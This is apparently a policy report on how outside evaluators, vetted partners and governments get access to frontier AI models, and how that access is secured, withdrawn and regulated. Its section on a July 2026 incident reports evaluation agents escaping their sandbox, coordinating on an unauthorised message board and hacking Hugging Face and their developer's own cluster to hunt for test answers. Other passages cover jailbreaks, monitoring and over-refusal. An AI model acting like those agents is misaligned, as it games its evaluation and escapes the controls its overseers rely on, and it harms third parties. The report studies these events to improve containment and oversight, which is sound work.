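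An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. Showing that the ability is absent is much harder. Suppose an evaluator picks 3,000 requests at random from a large collection of dangerous ones, and the model refuses them all. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that the model would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000 requests from that collection. But this result is very little evidence about how the model would respond to a type of request that nobody thought to include.

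Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying a model is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An evaluator who can only send requests to the finished product also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

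Log-probabilities make some of these measurements much easier. If a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator needs hundreds of thousands of samples to measure that rate. If the interface shows the token's probability, the evaluator needs only one query.

With white-box access, evaluators can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model or to its input would affect the output. A program can use them to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Casper and colleagues note that this often produces nonsensical-looking strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Attackers have found such strings using open models and then used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. A black-box evaluator can do the same, but may miss weaknesses that only the closed model has.

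Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore still be very helpful to someone who steals its weights and retrains it. An evaluator who can only query the public version could not find this out.

Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by tailoring its answers to their politics. An evaluator could train a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than neutral-looking answers, although the classifier may have failed because it was badly designed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

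*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, show how the system would behave in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Queries are a reasonable way to check whether a product refuses common dangerous requests, but they can't support a claim that the model would be harmless in the hands of someone who could retrain it.

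### How much access evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

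*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no early access and could use models only as any customer can. The few with earlier or special access mainly sent the models queries. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Some evaluators have had better access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and told them how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak. Information about a developer's own tests is harder to get. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, but METR learned much less from that assurance than it would have from the results themselves.

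Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an evaluation proves. At the lowest level, evaluators spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months gathering their own evidence. The two highest levels require continuous monitoring and aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an evaluation at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. Even $600,000 is less than 1 percent of the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4, so the fee is probably not the main obstacle for a leading developer, which may lose much more money through staff time and a delayed launch.

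### RUSI's map of the risks

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues published a framework for identifying the risks of each kind of access. They consulted 39 experts, including people from developers, evaluators and governments, either in three online workshops between October and December 2025 or individually. Google supported the project. The report says its views aren't necessarily Google's, but Google has an interest in how much access evaluators get.

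The framework has seven categories of risk. It adds weaponisation (using a model to cause real harm) as a possible outcome of the others. The table shows the ratings for querying a model, reading its internals and writing to them.

| Risk | What happens | Querying | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone takes the weights or distils the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
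| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive information by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the evaluation and someone exploits it | Medium | Not rated | High |
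| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |

A high rating means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean the attack is likely or would do great damage. For example, querying gets a high rating for jailbreaks because a jailbreak is a query, not because evaluators often misuse their accounts.

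Some of these expert judgements are debatable. Hurel and colleagues give no rating for access persistence under read access, but a forgotten account that can still read the weights would be a serious problem. They also rate credential compromise as medium for all three kinds of access, although a stolen login that can change the model is far more dangerous than one that can only query it. They expect to revise the ratings as evidence accumulates.

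Compromised credentials and persistent access can make any of the other risks worse. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a 2025 attack on Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift access to the databases, then used them to take large amounts of data. Attackers could use an evaluator's stolen login in the same way.

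Closing accounts promptly reduces this risk. Suppose an evaluator needs a login for four weeks, but the developer forgets to cancel it for another year. The login is then open to theft for 14 times as long as necessary. Because the evaluator isn't using it for most of that time, a stranger might log in without anyone noticing.

### Which risks matter at which stage

Hurel and colleagues cover evaluations both before and after release but don't give separate ratings for them. Some risks clearly change at launch, though.

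Before release, the ratings for read and write access matter most, because a thief would get a model that isn't yet on sale and a tampered checkpoint may become the product. Training data is especially sensitive at this stage because it may reveal the developer's newest methods. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as high risk for capability reconstruction.

Querying is more sensitive before release than its ratings suggest, because an evaluator's account may be an outsider's only way to reach the model and may have no filters. After release, an ordinary evaluation account adds little to the risk of distillation or jailbreaks, because millions of customers can send the same requests. But an account with access to a helpful-only variant remains dangerous.

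Test results can become more dangerous when a model launches. Before release, most people who obtained a list of working jailbreaks would have no model to use them on, and the developer would have time to fix the weaknesses. Once the model is on sale, anyone with the list can try the jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues rate access to evaluation data as high risk for accidental exposure, so developers and evaluators should protect their reports at least until the weaknesses are fixed.

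Access to the machines that run the model also matters more after release, because those machines then serve customers. Hurel and colleagues rate this access as high risk for credential compromise and access persistence. Old evaluation accounts also accumulate, since each new model brings another round of testing.

### An example: fine-tuning an unreleased checkpoint

Suppose an evaluator asks to fine-tune a checkpoint of an unreleased model for 20 business days, to test whether a few hundred training examples would make it help with dangerous biology. In Hurel and colleagues' matrix, this counts as write access, which has more high ratings than any other kind of access.

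Before granting fine-tuning access, the developer should ask whether the evaluator could answer its question with less. Querying a helpful-only variant would show what the model can do without its safety training, but it might miss knowledge that only further training brings out. An evaluator that needs to know what a thief could do with the weights can therefore reasonably ask to fine-tune the model.

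An evaluator can fine-tune a model without having a copy of its weights. They upload examples to the developer's servers, which train a disposable copy of the checkpoint and let the evaluator query the result. Because customers never use that copy, a backdoor hidden in the examples wouldn't reach them.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls. They make both the developer and the evaluator responsible for the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones, and they assign no controls to the evaluator alone. The table shows one way to divide the work in this example.

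| Controls | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Isolates the copy, blocks exports, allows only fine-tuning and queries, requires hardware security keys, and sets logins to expire on day 20 | Uses the keys and follows the access rules |
| Procedural | Approves named people, logs their sessions and watches for unusual activity | Screens and trains staff, stores transcripts securely and reports dangerous findings privately |
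| Contractual | Promises not to punish good-faith research and agrees what the evaluator may publish | Agrees not to distil the model, to report any breach and to delete data afterwards |

The contract should also require the evaluator to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a set number of hours. Successful fine-tuning may produce a copy that is more willing to help with biological weapons than any model the developer intends to sell. Transcripts from that copy could be hazardous even if the weights never leave the building.

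The developer needs session logs to catch a thief, but the logs may also reveal the test questions, and the developer could then train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to work where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. The developer and evaluators could agree to record logins and data volumes as usual but keep the questions sealed unless there is an alarm.

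Hardware might eventually enforce such an agreement. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tested mutually private evaluations with Anthropic and the UK institute using protected Nvidia chips, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The chip has to keep the evaluator's secrets from the developer. Physical attacks like TEE.fail are a particular concern because the developer may own the machine.

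On day 20 the logins expire automatically. The developer ends any open sessions, cancels the keys and tokens, deletes the fine-tuned copies and checks that the old logins no longer work. The evaluator deletes the material it promised to delete and confirms this in writing. Both sides then look for dormant accounts, including those of people who left during the project.

Deleting everything would make the findings impossible to check later. The developer could keep an encrypted copy of the original checkpoint, and the evaluator could keep the test questions and a redacted record of the results. If someone disputes the findings, the developer can open a new, temporary account for a repeat test. The evaluator's staff will remember what they saw after their access ends, so their duty of confidentiality has to continue.

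### Is the risk of leaks a good reason to refuse?

Developers have reason to be careful about giving evaluators access. Log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. An evaluator may also have far fewer security staff than the developer, which would make it an easier target for a state. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access.

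Evaluators complain that this caution also protects developers from scrutiny. A British government paper cited by Hurel and colleagues found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies worry about security and commercial secrets. Casper and colleagues say that industry has lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021, for example, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

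There is little public evidence of evaluators leaking secrets. Hurel and colleagues illustrate their categories with real incidents, but most of these had nothing to do with evaluations. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which began when Meta gave the weights to approved researchers. That leak is a good argument against handing over the weights, but not much of one against letting evaluators run deeper tests on the developer's own machines.

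With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can run almost any test on the model's internals but can't copy the parameters. The interface has to be designed carefully, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues describe this as an open research problem. In the meantime, evaluators could work at the developer's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

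On this evidence, security is a good reason to control how evaluators work but rarely a good reason to limit them to queries. Security is an even weaker reason to give them only a week. Extending access from one week to four exposes the account to theft for longer, but it doesn't show the evaluator any new kind of secret. The short deadlines probably have more to do with launch dates and staff time.

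Experts disagree about how much access is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could already safely offer grey-box access, which gives evaluators substantial information about the model. Hurel and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" undefined. Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent mediators quickly settle disputes over access, and that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company's claims. That might discourage companies from refusing access for weak reasons. But evaluators currently depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so one that harshly criticized a refusal might not be invited back.

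### When the model escapes the test

Safe access also depends on where the test runs. To measure a model's full abilities, evaluators often switch off the safeguards that customers get, and in a cybersecurity test they then tell the model to break into computer systems. Hurel and colleagues focus on attacks and mistakes by people. They mention misbehaviour by the model but largely leave it out of their framework.

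An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 shows how serious this gap is. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they escaped those limits and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026).

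About 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to METR's figures in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and used four accounts belonging to other people on four outside services. Some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

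The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted, but they continued the attack because they wrongly believed the program would also check how they had found the answer.

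OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but that the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and removed exposed credentials. It finished on 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

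Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused some of its training. It began building more isolated test environments and tightened access to model weights. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

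OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff were unsure whether the alarm was real and let the test continue. AI agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. If the 70,000 messages and files were spread evenly over six days, the agents would have exchanged about 240 of them in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to shut down the activity automatically.

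OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so it may do less well on a different one. OpenAI also found that giving the models ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Testing under those conditions would be safer but might not show what the models could do without them. Monitoring is more useful here because it can let someone stop the test without changing the models' abilities.

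The incident affects how developers should set up access for outside evaluators, though it isn't evidence that those evaluators are careless, since OpenAI was running the evaluation itself. An API keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but if the evaluator connects the model to tools, the model's commands may run on the evaluator's machines. An evaluator with a small staff would then have to contain a model that got past OpenAI's defences. The access agreement should therefore specify who monitors the test environment, and either side should be able to stop the test immediately. Models have also escaped from internal tests at Anthropic.

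For the investigation afterwards, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In their opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This suggests that a developer can let outsiders examine very sensitive records without handing the records over.

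But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first message on the board dated from 12 May, and the attack on OpenAI's own network lasted until 19 July. The public must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's account for most of the missed warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends retraining without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

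## What happens when a model is released to a chosen few, and can it be withdrawn?

Outside evaluators usually need a model for a few weeks to run a fixed set of tests, while the partners in a restricted release use it for their daily work. Each partner brings its own staff, contractors and software suppliers, so the developer chooses the organisations but not most of the people who can log in.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

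Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview, so that the organisations behind widely used software could find and fix flaws in it before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Partners use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform, without receiving its weights.

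In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on Anthropic's less powerful models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that individuals can apply for the first level, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can get Red Team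 Access, which covers simulated attacks. Anthropic relaxes the filters further at higher levels but carries out more checks.

Anthropic verifies each applicant's identity or business registration and asks how they will use Claude. An organisation that wants Defense Access must also confirm that it uses multifactor login and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will need a login method that resists phishing, and it won't be able to use long-lived keys.

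In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described a programme of the same name with two kinds of special access. Vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. OpenAI now calls this access Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

Individual applicants go through identity checks, including a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires them to log in with a physical security key. Organisations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and can connect to it only from approved network addresses.

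OpenAI's contract also forbids customers to share their logins or sell access to anyone else, according to its *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike* (the Albanian version of an application page). Customers must immediately report any suspected unauthorised use, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. Anthropic distributes its model more widely in one respect. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning product in August and that partners' security tools would soon include it too. A tool that only scans code and suggests repairs is harder to misuse than an open prompt, but including the model in a partner's tool means relying on that company's security as well.

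Both developers also want records of what vetted customers do. Anthropic's programme requires data retention, so the company keeps customers' prompts and the model's answers for a time and can investigate them later. OpenAI doesn't exempt vetted customers from retention by default. Retention can be a problem for a bank or hospital that can't let a supplier store its data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention.

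Identity checks can exclude people who won't give their real names and make it easier to trace those who do. But the checks can't show what an approved employee will do later or whom that employee will let use their computer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

### Uninvited users of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating but didn't confirm most of the story. The table lists the claims separately, based on SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to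 Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment | Anthropic |
| Nothing indicates that the activity spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic |
| Members of a private online forum got in on 7 April and used the model regularly afterwards | Bloomberg's unnamed source, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration |
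| They used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models | Bloomberg |
| They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, helped by details from the Mercor breach | Bloomberg |
| They were curious and didn't use the model for hacking | The unnamed source |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed source |

The screenshots and the demonstration are good evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview, but much weaker evidence of what the group did with it during those two weeks. By one account, the group avoided hacking tasks to escape detection, which is less reassuring than if it had no interest in hacking.

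Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation as of early December 2026. It is therefore still unclear which vendor was involved, whether Anthropic's monitoring had detected the group before Bloomberg's report, and whether the claim about other unreleased models was true.

If the reports are right, the most useful missing control was an ordinary check that the account making a request has permission to use the model it asks for. With that check, someone who guesses the right address without permission gets an error message. The group had to guess, which suggests that nobody had told the contractor's employee where the model was, and that the login worked there anyway. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security gave a similar account in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying the users had reportedly only changed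 a model name.

A permission check wouldn't have helped if the employee was allowed to test Mythos Preview. The developer would have needed to make the login hard to share by tying it to a physical key and accepting connections only from the contractor's network. Even then, a determined insider could have typed in friends' questions. To catch that, the developer or the contractor would have had to watch for use that didn't match assigned work. Two weeks of regular use should have given them a fair chance of noticing.

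Anthropic could also have given the model a random name with almost no effort. The naming pattern was less secret than usual after the Mercor breach in March. But a hard-to-guess name adds only a small obstacle, because every legitimate user has to know it.

According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, when Anthropic approves an organisation for a special programme, the access works only in the workspaces the organisation chooses. A company can therefore keep the model away from most of its staff.

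David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*) that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. As in Nevo's example of 50 trusted employees, many people's small risks add up to a large one. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, which is a guess, though a state could have tried the same method.

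The group gained access to a model, but nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. This is an important difference from the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, which also happened during restricted release but put the weights into circulation. Anthropic could end the group's access by cancelling a login or correcting a permission. It couldn't take back any answers the group had saved, and this model's answers might include working attacks on software.

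### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

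The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells Anthropic's models. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had raised concerns about jailbreaks, and that the government also cited the risk of diversion, meaning the technology could reach people it wasn't meant for.

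Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But a hole in Fable 5's filters is more worrying than one in a weaker model's, because Fable 5's filters restrict access to Mythos 5's abilities. Officials also couldn't know whether someone would soon find a larger hole.

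The public has heard much more of Anthropic's side than the government's. Duncan (2026) reported on 18 June that the government still hadn't officially explained the order, and that a bipartisan group of House members had written to demand answers.

Some organisations kept a powerful model throughout because the order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview. The industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco both confirmed that they could still use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The order was prompted by a handful of minor flaws, yet it left some companies with a model that had found thousands of serious ones. That makes more sense if the government mainly wanted to control which countries had the capability.

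On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these the government had insisted on. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (US Senate, 2026), five senators asked the administration to explain its legal authority for any model changes it had demanded under threat of export controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week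 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

### What a developer can switch off

The June suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours if no copy runs on a customer's own machines. It can also withdraw one model while leaving others running, or cut off a single organisation.

Sorting users by nationality is much harder. A developer usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which reveals their nationality. A French engineer working in California looks like any other Californian user. A developer with 200 million users that guessed nationality correctly 99 percent of the time would still get two million people wrong.

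Business accounts make this even harder. Greenberg Traurig points out that employees may use a model indirectly, through a sales platform or an automated coding agent that sends requests on their behalf. The developer sees only the company's API key, so no one outside the company could know which employee, of which nationality, started the request.

A vetted programme gives the developer finer control over access because it has already identified its users. When OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its identity checks for Daybreak Blue, it removed access from the affected individuals without shutting out everyone else. Those affected had to apply again, with no guarantee of success. Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 selectively if it had run such checks on every customer, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people who only wanted help with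 ordinary work.

The order also applied within Anthropic, so its foreign employees couldn't use the two models. Some of them might otherwise have helped repair the safeguards. A developer that expects such orders would need to know the nationality of everyone with access, including staff, and plan for working without some of its staff.

### Repairing a model that is already on sale

Withdrawing a model is a crude response to a jailbreak that affects one narrow kind of request. The developer can usually add or retrain a classifier instead, which updates the safeguards on every hosted copy without retraining the model itself.

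Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore get an answer that the classifier's rules prohibit but that wouldn't help an attacker much. Anthropic considered the technique described in Amazon's report to be this kind of jailbreak. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

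The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If it let exactly 1 percent through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 similar attempts should be easy to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to look for such patterns.

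The repair made the product worse for honest customers, because the classifier now flags harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes each blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A developer that responds to every reported jailbreak by blocking a wider range of requests will gradually take away the abilities its customers are paying for.

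Anthropic therefore proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to grade jailbreaks before deciding how to respond. Under the draft, the grade depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have helped the company and the government settle their dispute in less than 18 days, but somebody would still have had to decide which score justifies a withdrawal and who applies the scale.

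### What a withdrawal costs customers

A customer that had connected Fable 5 to its software had to find every place that used the model. Greenberg Traurig warned that some systems automatically adopt a supplier's latest model, so a company could have depended on Fable 5 without deciding to. It advised companies to check their model names, routing rules and fallback settings.

Opus 4.8 was still available, but before switching models, a bank may have to test the replacement, check that its contracts allow it and make sure that its data rules still apply. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it. Losing a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

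Planned retirement is much easier to deal with. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and it has told the remaining users to move to a newer model before then.

The five senators worried that an unpredictable withdrawal would have a lasting effect, because customers might avoid American models for important work and allies might doubt that the models would be available when needed. They noted that OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration. They also reported that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 suspension. A rise in one share price is weak evidence that customers are switching, but a company choosing a supplier would have good reason to consider the risk of withdrawal, since an open model it has already downloaded will keep working regardless of what the US government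 decides.

### The argument over gatekeeping

Developers restrict a dangerous model partly to keep criminals from using it and partly to give defenders time. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A software maker with early access to such a model can find and repair flaws before attackers can use one.

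Defenders have used the time to find flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. By early June Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and by October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

These totals count the flaws the partners found, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the update. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. If a company finds 500 flaws in a month and can repair only 100, its list of the remaining 400 would be very useful to a thief. Unless repairs speed up, giving more people the model may make such lists longer without making anyone safer.

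Critics object to who gets access first. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, which helps defend American civilian networks, received full access only around 10 June. The NSA already had it in April. If Bloomberg's account is right, members of an online forum also had it then, about two months before CISA.

Foreign defenders have had a harder time getting access. Anthropic's June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, but the export order came ten days later. Until October, only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that such treatment encourages other countries to build their own models or rely on Chinese open ones. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but its main criticism is the lack of accountability. Each company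 sets its own tiers, and those refused access may have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff, for example, can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

Gatekeeping can also bring developers too close to governments. RUSI warns that a company negotiating its own terms in private has little power to refuse official demands, and that trusted status may be worth a lot in government contracts. Shared public rules would make it easier for a company to refuse such demands.

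Another objection is that focusing on a few exceptional models distracts from ordinary security, such as strong logins, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. The Mythos Preview incident supports this, since intruders apparently used a contractor's login and a guessed address to get into the most closely watched restricted release of the year. Attackers also don't always need the best model. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model that anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

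The two aims can be compatible. Anthropic and OpenAI now require more secure logins for access, which gives applicants a reason to improve them. But these rules mostly protect the accounts that use the AI model. A water company could meet all of them and still have an old, unpatched computer controlling its pumps.

Strict filters can also hinder defenders while they are responding to an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests, according to the senators. Analysing an attack requires looking at malicious code, which the filters are meant to catch. Vetted access is supposed to solve this problem, but only for organisations that apply before they need it.

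## What do laws and company policies require in each phase?

As of December 2026, the laws that cover closed frontier models mostly require a developer to publish a document describing how it manages risk and to follow it. They rarely set a minimum level of security. Some duties begin when training starts, but others begin only at launch and so don't protect checkpoints from theft before then.

### California's SB 53

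California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or has started a training run intended to exceed that threshold. A developer can therefore have duties before its model is finished. Most of these duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

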